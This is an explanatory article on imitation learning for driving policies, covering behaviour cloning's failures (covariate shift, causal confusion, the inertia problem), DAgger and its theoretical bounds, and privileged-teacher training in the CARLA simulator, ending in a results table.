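# Expert correction on the learner's own states: DAgger and privileged teachers for driving policies

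## What goes wrong when a driving policy only copies recorded driving?

A driving policy is a program that maps what a car observes to a steering and speed decision, or to a planned path for the next few seconds. Engineers can write the policy as a set of rules, or they can record an expert driving and train a neural network to imitate the expert. The expert may be a person or, in a simulator, an automated planner. The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's actions on the expert's own recorded driving. It goes back at least to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau used a shallow network called ALVINN to show that camera and laser data could be enough to follow a road.

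Cloned policies can drive well, but they also fail in ways that more recordings do not reliably fix. The best-known response, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), adds training data that cloning leaves out. The policy drives, an expert supplies the correct action for the states it reached, and training continues with those answers added.

The recordings consist of N moments. Each has an observation *o* (a camera image and the car's own speed, say), a navigation command *c* such as "turn left at the next junction", and the action *a* that the expert took. Training looks for the parameters θ that bring the predictions of the policy π closest to those actions. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write this as

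$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\pi(o_i, c_i; \theta), a_i)$$

where ℓ measures the difference between two actions. Every term in the sum concerns a moment that the expert's driving brought about. Nothing in it depends on where the car would have gone had the policy been at the wheel.

This omission does not matter in open loop, where the policy makes predictions on fixed recordings and the next frame is the one the expert's car recorded, whatever the policy outputs. In closed loop, the policy's actions determine what it observes next. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026), a study of how researchers test driving policies, stresses that real driving is closed-loop because a driver's earlier decisions, including bad ones, produce the scenes the driver then has to handle.

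### How a small steering error grows

On straight roads, the automated expert of Codevilla and colleagues holds the middle of its lane at 35 km/h. Suppose a policy cloned from it makes a small steering error that leaves the car pointing one degree to the right. At that speed the car drifts about 17 centimetres sideways every second. After three seconds it is half a metre off centre, and the camera shows the kerb nearer and the lane markings at a different angle. The expert was hardly ever in this position, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of steering out of it. The policy still produces an output, perhaps the "straight ahead" that fits most of its training frames. As the offset grows, the view becomes less familiar and the next error is likely to be larger than the first, until eventually a wheel crosses the line.

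Covariate shift is a difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets in use. New weather or an unfamiliar town can also cause it. In this example, the town and the weather are unchanged, and the policy's own driving took the car out of the recorded range.

Some errors do less harm than others. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) explain that random steering noise may only make the car weave a little around the expert's line, whereas a steady bias to one side ends in a crash. Imitation can fail even with a large dataset. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo trained a policy on 30 million examples of real expert driving, about 60 days' worth. Its input was a top-down drawing of the road and the objects on it, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. With pure imitation,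 the policy still got stuck behind, or hit, a car parked at the side of a narrow street when it could have nudged past. The researchers attribute these failures to errors accumulating in closed loop.

A small displacement can turn a sensible output into a dangerous one. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a test in the CARLA driving simulator in which a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the policy's car. The researchers took one such scene and moved the car by hand. The policy correctly slowed as the gap closed to six metres, but at shorter distances it predicted ordinary driving at 36 km/h, straight into the other vehicle.

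A test can hide this problem by correcting the policy's steering. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of closed-loop tests in CARLA, comes with a controller that sometimes replaces the policy's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this replacement off on ten routes. The driving score of UniAD, an end-to-end network, fell from 53.42 to 19.76, and it no longer completed any route successfully. The score of VAD, a network of similar design, barely changed (52.37 before, 52.49 after). Policies therefore differ a good deal in how much their own steering harms their driving, and a test that corrects the steering cannot show this difference.

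### Braking because the brake light is on

A policy can also fail by relying on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, while Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. The dashboard has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver brakes. Both models reach a low training error, but on the road B drives well and A does not, because A has learnt to brake only when the indicator is lit.

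When the expert brakes for a pedestrian, the braking lasts a second or more, and the indicator is already on in every frame except the first. The rule "brake when the indicator is on" therefore fits the recordings almost perfectly. But once A drives the car itself, the indicator comes on only if A brakes. Since A brakes only if the indicator is already on, it never starts braking when a pedestrian steps into the road.

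This is causal confusion, which means relying on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what causes it. De Haan and colleagues call the indicator a nuisance variable, meaning an observed quantity that correlates with the expert's action but does not influence it. The failure is odd because A does worse than B despite having strictly more information.

The dashboard is a constructed example, but the same paper also reports experiments. The researchers trained policies on simple control tasks and Atari games, with and without the player's previous action in the input. In the games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the symbol predicted held-out expert moves better but played worse.

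Driving policies rarely receive their previous action directly, but they can often infer it from past frames or the car's speed. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car that waits at a red light and pulls away on green. The expert brakes at every step until the light changes, then applies the throttle at every step. At ten decisions a second, a minute of such driving contains 600 decisions, and a policy that merely repeats the last action gets 599 of them right. It misses the switch from brake to throttle, so in closed loop it keeps braking and never pulls away.

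In this form of causal confusion, usually called copycat behaviour, the policy infers its previous action from its history or speed and repeats it. Wen and colleagues expect this wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the input reveals past actions, as in most driving. In tests on simulated walking and reaching robots, they measured how accurately a policy's next action could be predicted from its previous nine. The clone was more predictable than the expert on all six tasks, and on a one-legged hopping robot its prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. The more predictable clones also tended to perform worse, and some clones controlling a running robot never moved from rest. Bansal and colleagues warn that a driving policy shown its past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if it is already slowing down.

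### A stopped car that stays stopped

The best-known case from a driving simulator is the "inertia problem", which Codevilla and colleagues reported in 2019. Their policy received one camera image, a navigation command and the car's speed. They could not simply mask the speed, because a policy cannot learn from a single image when to accelerate or brake without knowing how fast the car is going. But in the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary the next moment. The policy learned to associate low speed with no throttle, so it stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

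An automated expert drove around one CARLA town until the researchers had 100 usable hours of data. They then tested the trained policies on 25 trips per task, in that town and a new one, in familiar and new weather. A trip ended in failure if the car had a serious collision or ran out of time. The researchers attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before the timeout.

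The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data, most clearly in the new town in new weather with no other traffic. There, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips and ran out of time on 4%, while one trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. With moderate traffic, timeouts rose from 6% to 28%.

A timeout is not always caused by inertia, though not much else would stop a car on empty streets. In the new town under familiar weather, timeouts on empty streets instead fell from 13% to 8% with more data. The researchers also found that changing only the random seed could drastically change a policy's results. But the rise in inertia failures appears in averages over four training runs, which are better evidence than a comparison of any two policies.

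Codevilla and colleagues attribute the worse performance with more data to bias, because extra hours of driving add mostly common patterns, which then outweigh the rare ones. Bias may not be the whole explanation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) compared robot-arm policies trained on small and large datasets drawn from exactly the same distribution. The larger dataset sometimes gave slightly worse performance, and they could not explain why.

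As a remedy, the 2019 policy also had to predict the car's speed from the image, which pushed it to use visual cues such as a clear road ahead. In the new town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty streets but only from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic, and some cars still failed to restart. A cruder remedy would be to apply more throttle, but Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* that a car that sets off more readily hits other cars more often. They therefore count collisions and failures to restart together.

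The problem persisted in later policies. Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, in *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents*, saw a camera-based policy fail to restart at traffic lights, or set off on red because the opposing traffic had started to move. They also note that TransFuser, another widely used policy, has a hand-written rule that makes the car creep forward after it has been still for 55 seconds. In late 2025, *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* still described current planners as liable to continue their current motion instead of responding to what they see. On Bench2Drive, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that UniAD and VAD were stationary 46% and 48% of the time, against 20% for a rule-based planner with access to the simulator's true state. They do not say why, and a car can get stuck for reasons other than causal confusion.

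### Why a low error on recordings proves little

The usual check in machine learning is to hold back part of the data and measure the policy's prediction error on it. This check can't detect covariate shift because the held-back recordings show the same expert in the middle of the same lanes. They contain no frames taken half a metre off centre, so the error doesn't measure what the policy would do there. The check is also misleading when there is causal confusion. The brake light goes with braking in the held-back recordings just as it does in the training set, so predicting braking from the light lowers the error.

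De Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions. The policy with the record predicted held-out driving better than the policy without it (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving in the game, however, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice the collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though results varied widely between runs.

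Codevilla and colleagues (2018) trained many policies and compared their prediction error with their driving in CARLA. The two were only weakly correlated, and policies with identical error could drive very differently. The correlation was stronger when they measured the error on cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side, presumably because those views are closer to what a car sees after it has drifted off course. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison with longer routes and more measures of driving quality, and found an even weaker correlation. They argue that this is partly because recorded driving is nearly all uneventful, and partly because the error measure can give the same score to a swerve into an empty lane and a swerve into an occupied one. They also mention a planner with no vision that ranked competitively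 on a leaderboard based on recordings.

Changing an input and observing the result is more informative. *CausalVAD* (2026) reports tests that set the speed reading to zero or to an unrealistic 100 metres per second to see whether a planner follows the number or checks it against the scene. Such tests can expose a shortcut, but they do not supply the correct action.

An expert could say what to do in both situations. The car half a metre off centre should steer back. The car standing at a green light should go, and that example would weaken the link between low speed and no throttle. Codevilla and colleagues name two ways to separate real causes from accidental ones: demonstrations in the policy's own states, or an explicit causal model. Researchers disagree about whether the two failures are distinct. The practical question is whether asking an expert about the states the learner (the policy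 in training) reaches by its own driving would cure both failures.

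## How does DAgger work, and what does it guarantee?

DAgger lets the learner drive and asks the expert for the correct action in the states the learner reaches, which is called on-policy labelling. For example, if the learner drifts half a metre off centre, the expert labels that state with the steering needed to return. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced the algorithm, along with a limit on how much worse than the expert the resulting policy can be.

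### The algorithm line by line

Write π\* for the expert, π̂ᵢ for the learner's policy in round *i*, and 𝒟 for the dataset. The procedure is short:

1. Start with an empty dataset 𝒟 and any policy π̂₁.
2. In each round *i* from 1 to *N*:
   - form the mixed driver πᵢ = βᵢπ\* + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ;
   - let πᵢ drive for *T* steps, once or several times;
   - ask the expert for its action π\*(*s*) in every state *s* on the way;
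   - add the pairs (*s*, π\*(*s*)) to 𝒟;
   - train the next policy, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on all of 𝒟.
3. Return whichever π̂ᵢ does best on validation.

The mixing weight βᵢ is the probability, at each step, that the expert controls the car instead of the learner. Ross and colleagues usually set β₁ = 1, so the expert drives the whole first round and the first trained policy is an ordinary behaviour clone. In the simplest version, β is zero from the second round on. It can also shrink gradually, for instance by half each round, because an early policy makes many mistakes and may reach states that a better one will never visit. The theory only requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

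The label is always the expert's action, whoever is driving. Suppose the learner drifts towards the kerb in round two and outputs "straight ahead". The expert's label is "steer left", but the learner's action moves the car, so it drifts further and the next label is a sharper left. One bad rollout (a closed-loop drive by a policy, with the states it visits) produces a series of labelled examples from states the expert never visits. The expert has to label these states but doesn't have to control the car, though some later variants for human drivers do give the expert control.

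Each round trains on all the labels collected so far, including those from states that only earlier, worse policies reached. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, a set of lecture notes by Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), explains why this works. Each new batch is a smaller fraction of the dataset than the one before, so the policy should change less and less between rounds. Once it has settled, the states in the dataset resemble those the next policy will reach.

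DAgger ends by choosing the best policy from all its iterations, because the last one is not necessarily the best. The choice should depend on each policy's error on the states it visits itself, so validation has to use rollouts of the candidates. Held-out recordings of the expert would bring back the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's that DAgger is meant to solve.

### Two bounds on the cost of imitation

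Suppose every step of a drive has a cost between 0 and 1, say 1 whenever the car is off the road. Let *J*(π) be the expected total cost of a drive of *T* steps under policy π, which is at most *T*. For a cloned policy, let ε be the probability that it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states of the expert's drives. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

Over *T* steps, the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once is at most *T*ε. After that disagreement, the car may be in states the expert never visited, where ε does not limit its error rate, and in the worst case it loses 1 at every step. Multiplying the chance of *T*ε by a loss of up to *T* gives the *T*²ε bound. In some problems a clone does lose this much, so no proof using only ε could remove the square.

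The second theorem measures ε on the policy's own states. It also needs a number for recoverability, meaning how little one wrong action costs if the expert takes over afterwards. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the expected cost of the rest of the drive if the car takes action *a* in state *s* and the expert drives from then on. The bound *u* is a number large enough that

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

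for every action in every state that the learner reaches. With ε now measured on those states,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon .$$

The proof compares a series of shared drives. In the first, the learner drives all *T* steps. In the next, it drives *T* − 1 steps and the expert drives the last one. The handover comes one step earlier each time, until the expert drives throughout. If π₁:ₜ denotes the drive in which the learner has the first *t* steps, then

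$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right].$$

In any two neighbouring drives in this series, the learner controls both up to step *t* − 1, so they reach step *t* with the same distribution of states. At step *t*, one takes the learner's action and the other takes the expert's, and the expert controls both from the next step onwards. The difference in cost therefore comes from a single action by the learner. It is zero when the learner and expert agree and at most *u* when they don't. The probabilities of disagreement over the *T* steps add up to *T*ε, so the total difference is at most *uT*ε. Because the learner has always driven up to the step being compared, the bound depends on its error on the states it reaches itself.

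A drive of 1,000 steps lasts 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. With an error rate of ε = 0.001, the clone's bound, *T*²ε, is 1,000, which is the largest cost a drive can have, so the bound is uninformative. If the policy has the same error rate on its own states and *u* = 5, its excess cost is at most 5. But if one error is irrecoverable, *u* approaches *T* and the second bound also approaches 1,000. Bagnell and colleagues compare a wrong step on a flat field with one on a mountain ridge, where an equally careful walker faces worse consequences.

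How easily an expert can recover from a driving mistake depends on the situation. On an empty road, a single wrong steering command lasts a tenth of a second, and a competent expert can soon return the car to the middle of its lane. The same command next to a cyclist may cause a collision. Because *u* has to cover the worst action in any state the learner reaches, one dangerous state makes it large for the whole drive.

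### What the guarantee leaves out

The second theorem applies to any policy with a small error on its own states, but such a policy is hard to find because those states change whenever the policy does. Ross and colleagues solve this by treating the rounds as online learning. In each round, the learner chooses a policy and then finds out its loss on the states that policy reached. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. Retraining on all the data so far has this property when the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point).

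Let ε_N be the average error of that best single policy over the states from all *N* rounds. If the loss also upper-bounds the rate of disagreement with the expert, then after a number of rounds on the order of *uT*, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one policy in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

In the example above, *uT* is 5,000 rounds, and this version of the theorem assumes unlimited driving in each round. The theorem also does not directly cover most current driving policies, because a deep network's loss is not convex in its weights.

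The bound also depends on what the learner can represent. If no policy in its class can follow the expert through a certain kind of junction, ε_N stays high however many labels the expert supplies. The right-hand side of the bound also includes the expert's own cost, *J*(π\*). If the expert follows other cars too closely, DAgger trains the learner to do the same, and copying this flaw lowers the learner's loss.

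DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates this with a road along a cliff. Suppose a policy drives straight over the edge, and the expert's advice from then on is to keep going straight. That advice is easy to imitate, so the policy disagrees with the expert very little, and DAgger may select that policy.

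Their remedy, AggreVaTe, records costs as well as correct actions. The learner drives until a randomly chosen moment and tries some action, then the expert takes over and finishes the drive. The action is labeled with the cost of the rest of the drive, which is very high if the action leads over the cliff. Unlike DAgger, AggreVaTe requires the expert, or a simulation of the expert, to drive.

It can also go wrong when the expert is much better than any policy in the learner's class. Ross and Bagnell imagine a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe road. The expert drives the short road easily, so its costs make that road look better. The learner then takes the short road and falls, even though it could have driven the longer one.

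### Steering a kart round a floating track

The first driving test was in Super Tux Kart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart. The learner had to steer a kart at fixed speed around a track floating in space. The kart could fall off at any point, and the game would then put it back in the middle of the track. Ross and colleagues used a simple policy. Five times a second, it shrank the game image to 25 by 19 pixels and set the steering to a weighted sum of the pixels' colour values. A human expert supplied the correct steering with an analogue joystick.

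The experiment ran for 20 rounds, each adding one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The expert drove only in the first round. The researchers counted falls per lap to compare DAgger with cloning from the expert's laps and with SMILe, an earlier interactive method that drives with a random mixture of its successive policies.

Training the clone on more expert laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. SMILe improved, but after 20 rounds it still fell about twice per lap, partly because its random mixture sometimes picked a bad action. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds, and after 15 it had produced a policy that never fell. That is far fewer rounds than the theorem would require.

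This is good evidence that on-policy labelling deals with covariate shift, though only on one track and with a linear policy. The experiment barely tests causal confusion. The kart's speed was fixed, so the policy could not stop and then fail to restart. The policy also saw only the current image, so it had no record of its last action to copy.

A second experiment, in Super Mario Bros., tested the mixing weight. The expert was a planner with full access to the game's internal state. The score was the average distance covered on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped well before reaching one and its recordings had no examples of getting free. With DAgger, the learner got stuck in the early rounds, the expert labeled those states, and the learner eventually learned to escape.

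Halving β each round gave a distance of 3,030, slightly better than the 2,980 from removing the expert after round one. Ross and colleagues suggest that removing the expert so early filled the dataset with examples of Mario stuck in the same place, while an occasional expert action freed him and made the data more varied. But shrinking β by only a tenth per round, which kept the expert involved for longer, made learning much slower.

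### Cloning without the square

The difference between *T*² and *T* was long the main theoretical argument for asking the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this argument is much weaker than it looks. The older analysis counts the steps at which clone and expert disagree. Foster and colleagues instead train the clone with the logarithmic loss, which is already common in practice. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the expert's action. Summed over a drive, it measures how likely the policy is to choose the expert's action at every step, so training fits whole drives.

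Let *n* be the number of recorded drives, |Π| the number of policies in the learner's class and *R* the largest total cost of a drive. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the clone's excess cost is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the cost is up to 1 per step, *R* equals *T*, and the bound grows in proportion to *T* rather than *T*². DAgger's corresponding bound is on the order of *uT* log|Π|/*n*, which is no better unless *u* is well below 1.

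Until the clone and the expert first disagree, the car passes through the same states whichever of them is driving. The probability that they disagree somewhere in a drive is therefore the same on the expert's drives as on the clone's, and training on recordings can make it small. With the numbers from the earlier example, a clone that disagrees somewhere in one drive out of 1,000 has an excess cost of at most 1. The clone in that example disagreed at one *step* in 1,000, which could mean once in every drive. Both theorems are correct, but one measures error per drive and the other per step.

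Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with two states, two actions and *u* = 1 in which every method, including those that query the expert, has an excess cost of at least order *T*/*n*. So no interactive method can improve on the cloning bound in all cases. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's loss relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the task.

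These results assume that the expert is realizable, meaning that some policy in the learner's class can reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly from the learner's inputs. The experiments met this condition by giving the clone the same network architecture as the expert. The results also assume that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical policies do. DAgger keeps its advantage when the learner has separate parameters for each step.

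Realizability is a strong assumption for driving, since a human driver has more information than a camera network. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert at a small fraction of steps, the guarantee for ordinary cloning multiplies that fraction by *RT*, so the bound is again quadratic in *T*.

### When asking the expert provably helps

Foster and colleagues count whole drives, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states, because an interactive method doesn't have to request a label at every step of a rollout. In Stagger, their variant of DAgger, the learner drives, the expert labels one randomly chosen state, and the policy is updated immediately. Its guarantee is better than cloning's if an interactive label costs much less than *R*/*u* times as much as a recorded state. With *R* = 1,000 and *u* = 5, the ratio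 is 200, so an interactive label can cost many times more than a recorded state and still be worth buying. The analysis still assumes a realizable expert. In tests on four simulated robots with 1,000-step tasks, Stagger matched or beat cloning on several with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

Interaction can also make up for a learner's inability to copy the expert fully. Foster and colleagues give an example, which they call somewhat contrived, of a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very complicated and the second is simple. A learner trained only on recordings of the expert has to learn the first action well, because the recordings only show what to do after the expert's own first action. An interactive learner can get the first action wrong and learn to correct the mistake at the second step.

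*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general result. Its algorithm, OVI, needs to represent only the expert's value function, which gives the expected outcome of each action if the expert continues from there. Suppose an expert passes parked cars with a metre to spare or slightly more, varying arbitrarily between the two. A clone has to reproduce that pattern, whereas a learner using the value function only has to rate both distances as acceptable. The paper proves that this approach works when the learner queries the expert on its own drives, and that recordings alone are not enough without stronger assumptions.

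In simulated control tasks, OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, most clearly when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, its guarantee requires impractically many queries, growing with at least the fifth power of the number of steps. Some assumption about what the learner can represent also seems unavoidable. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, no method can guarantee efficient imitation if the learner cannot represent the expert's policy and the task has no special structure, even when the method can query the expert.

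Experts also make slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) model an expert that takes a random wrong action with probability η at each step, and ask how a learner can match that expert without the slips. If the learner has only recordings, the number of drives it needs can grow exponentially with their length. At η = 0.01, only about one 1,000-step drive in 23,000 contains no slip, which illustrates the difficulty. If the learner can query the expert in the states the learner reaches, and knows how the slips are distributed, the number of rounds it needs grows only with the square of the length. On-policy labelling can therefore filter out random errors, but it still copies an expert's consistent bad habits. The experiments involved arithmetic and language models, not vehicles.

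Steering raises a further difficulty because Foster and colleagues' argument requires the clone to match the expert exactly, which is possible for a choice between "left" and "right" but not for a continuous angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a clone's error while driving can then exceed its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The result applies when both expert and clone are smooth and deterministic, and it holds even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof uses two systems that cannot be distinguished from the recordings. The steering that stabilises one destabilises the other, so any clone that imitates the expert closely will fail in one of them.

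That is a worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways to limit the growth without querying the expert. Cloning works if the expert's drives are spread widely enough around the usual path. In their simulations, errors also grew less when the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time.

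*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) goes further and argues that continuous control does not require repeated queries to the expert. Adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording is enough, because the data then include small departures from the expert's path and the corrections that follow. For the car half a metre off centre, this would mean disturbing the expert's steering until the recordings include that position. The expert has to drive while the steering is disturbed, whereas DAgger requires only labels from the expert.

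## How does a teacher with extra information train a camera-based driver in a simulator?

On-policy labelling is easy in a simulator, where a crash only means a restart. An automated expert can supply the correct action at every time step, in any state the learner reaches. It doesn't have to interpret images, because the program already holds the position and speed of every car, the shape of the lanes and the colour of the lights. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is easy to record what a person does at the wheel, but hard for a person to look at sensor data from someone else's drive and name the right action.

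An automated expert that sees the simulator's true state is called a privileged teacher, and the policy it trains is the student. The student receives only what a real car would have, usually camera images, its own speed and a navigation command. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, write the training objective as, in slightly different notation,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d(\pi_\theta)}\left[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_S(s)),\; \pi_T(o_T(s))\big)\right]$$

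Here *d*(π_θ) is the distribution of states that the student π_θ reaches when it drives. In each state *s*, the student receives the observation *o*_S, the teacher π_T receives the fuller observation *o*_T, and the loss ℓ measures the difference between their outputs.

Most systems follow the same procedure:

1. Obtain a teacher that drives well from the true state.
2. Let the teacher or another expert drive, and train a first student on the recordings.
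3. Let the student drive, save both observations at each step, and label each step with the teacher's answer.
4. Retrain the student and return to step 3.
5. Discard the teacher. The finished student drives from its own sensors.

### Learning to act before learning to see

The best-known version is *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). The CARLA simulator comes with an autopilot that follows hand-written rules and has access to the simulator's internal state. The researchers recorded 100 of its drives, about four hours in all, and used them to train a teacher network by behaviour cloning. The teacher took as input an overhead map of a 64-metre square, with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. It output a series of waypoints, the positions the car should pass through next, which a conventional controller converted into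 steering, throttle and brake.

Since this teacher also learned by imitation, it could have had the usual trouble with unfamiliar positions. But a map is easy to alter, so the researchers rotated it by up to five degrees, shifted it by up to a metre, and moved the correct waypoints to match. This gave the teacher many examples of a car half a metre off centre, each with a path back to the lane, although the autopilot had never driven there. Altering a camera image in the same way would require working out what the camera would have seen from the new position.

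The second stage trained a student with one forward-facing camera. The student first learnt to match the teacher's waypoints on the autopilot's recordings, then drove by itself while the teacher labelled the states it reached. Skipping the recordings slowed training but gave the same final accuracy.

The teacher network can also provide waypoints for every navigation command in any state, whereas recordings of the autopilot contain only the manoeuvre it drove. The network has a separate output for each command (follow the lane, turn left, turn right, go straight), so a student halfway through a left turn also gets the waypoints for a right turn from the same spot.

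Chen and colleagues tested these components separately on routes with several turns, in a new town and new weather. A student that cloned the autopilot completed 20% of its trips, and one that cloned the teacher on the same recordings completed 16%. Letting the second student drive during training raised its completion rate to 64%. Training it on labels for all four commands instead raised the rate to 96%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

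On-policy data therefore raised the success rate by 48 percentage points on its own, but by only four points, or one route in 25, when added to the extra labels. Direct cloning also started from an unusually low success rate, which the researchers attribute partly to the lack of steering noise in the autopilot's recordings. The 2019 policy of Codevilla and colleagues, a clone trained with such noise, completed 92% of trips on the same task. The task also counted a trip as successful if the car reached its goal in time, even if it had hit something or run a red light. In this test, on-policy labels improved a clone trained on narrow data, but simpler additions produced most of the same improvement.

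In NoCrash, a harder benchmark, a trip counts as failed after a serious collision. In dense traffic, again in a new town and new weather, the student completed 85% of trips, compared with 67% for the policy of Codevilla and colleagues. An update to CARLA then changed the graphics and the behaviour of pedestrians. In the new version, the student completed 39% of trips, its teacher 45% and the autopilot 59%. The student was unlikely to do much better than its teacher, which failed more than half its trips.

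On the empty streets of the new town, the student completed every trip in familiar weather but only 70% in new weather, while the teacher completed 100% in both. Weather changes the student's camera images but not the teacher's map, and the student had practised in only four kinds of weather. The student's own driving added new positions on the road to its training data but did not add new kinds of weather.

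Covariate shift affects a network's perception of the road as well as its steering. Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler design, in which one network predicts the map from the camera image and a map-based policy drives from it. The maps looked good on held-out recordings, but slightly unfamiliar views produced wrong ones, and the car completed only 32% of trips in the new town and weather. Adding steering noise to a fifth of the recordings raised this to 62%, still far below the student's 100%. *Privileged to Predicted* (Özsüer, Akgün and Güney, 2023) reports a similar problem with replacing a driving agent's true map with one predicted from sensors. The prediction networks, trained on fixed datasets, did not generalise once the agent was learning by driving.

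### When extra rounds of DAgger made driving worse

DAgger's guarantee covers only the best policy in its sequence, and in dense city traffic later rounds can make the policy worse. In *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (2020), Prakash, Behl and colleagues applied DAgger to Codevilla and colleagues' driving network. They started with ten hours of expert driving in one CARLA town and measured how many of 100 trips the policy completed in dense traffic on the NoCrash benchmark.

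In the training town and weather, the policy trained with plain DAgger completed 46% of trips after one round, 46% after two and 36% after three. In new weather, it completed 41%, 39% and 38%. A policy cloned from recordings that included steering noise completed 45% in the training weather and 39% in new weather, so three rounds of expert labels brought no improvement over this much simpler method.

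The researchers attribute this to the mix of data. In a city, the student mostly drives straight along a lane, so each round adds many more examples of that and few of a pedestrian stepping out. Codevilla and colleagues had given the same explanation for why more expert recordings could make a cloned policy worse. All the new data also came from the training town, which made the policy more likely to overfit to that town.

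Prakash and colleagues made two changes. Instead of keeping every state from the student's drives, they kept only "critical" ones. The measure that worked best was the gap between the student's brake command *b* and the expert's, *b*\*. A state *s* was kept if

$$|b(s) - b^*(s)| > \alpha \max_{s'} |b(s') - b^*(s')|$$

where the maximum is over the states from the student's drives and α is a number below 1. They set the threshold so that about two hours of the first round's 15 hours of driving passed, then left it alone. As the student improved, fewer states passed, and training stopped once they amounted to less than half an hour.

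The other change was a replay buffer, a dataset of fixed size. DAgger's dataset grows every round, but this one stayed at ten hours because each new critical state replaced a randomly chosen example from the original expert recordings. This increased the share of difficult situations while keeping some ordinary driving in the dataset.

Using critical states alone raised success in the training conditions to 57% after three rounds, but success in new weather fell from 47% to 27% between the second and third rounds. Adding the buffer brought success to 58% in the training conditions and 54% in new weather. Also adding steering noise to the original recordings raised these figures to 63% and 60%. The combination makes sense because steering noise provides examples of recovering from sideways drift, while the critical states mostly involve braking too late.

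The researchers then ran each of the main policies three times in all four combinations of town and weather. They also tested DART, a method that keeps the expert driving and tunes the noise added to its actions. The table gives the percentage of trips completed.

| Policy | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with steering noise | 45 | 39 | 23 | 26 |
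| DART | 50 | 37 | 26 | 21 |
| DAgger with critical states, buffer and steering noise | 62 | 60 | 34 | 25 |
| Ensemble of its rounds | 66 | 56 | 36 | 35 |
| Expert | 71 | 72 | 41 | 43 |

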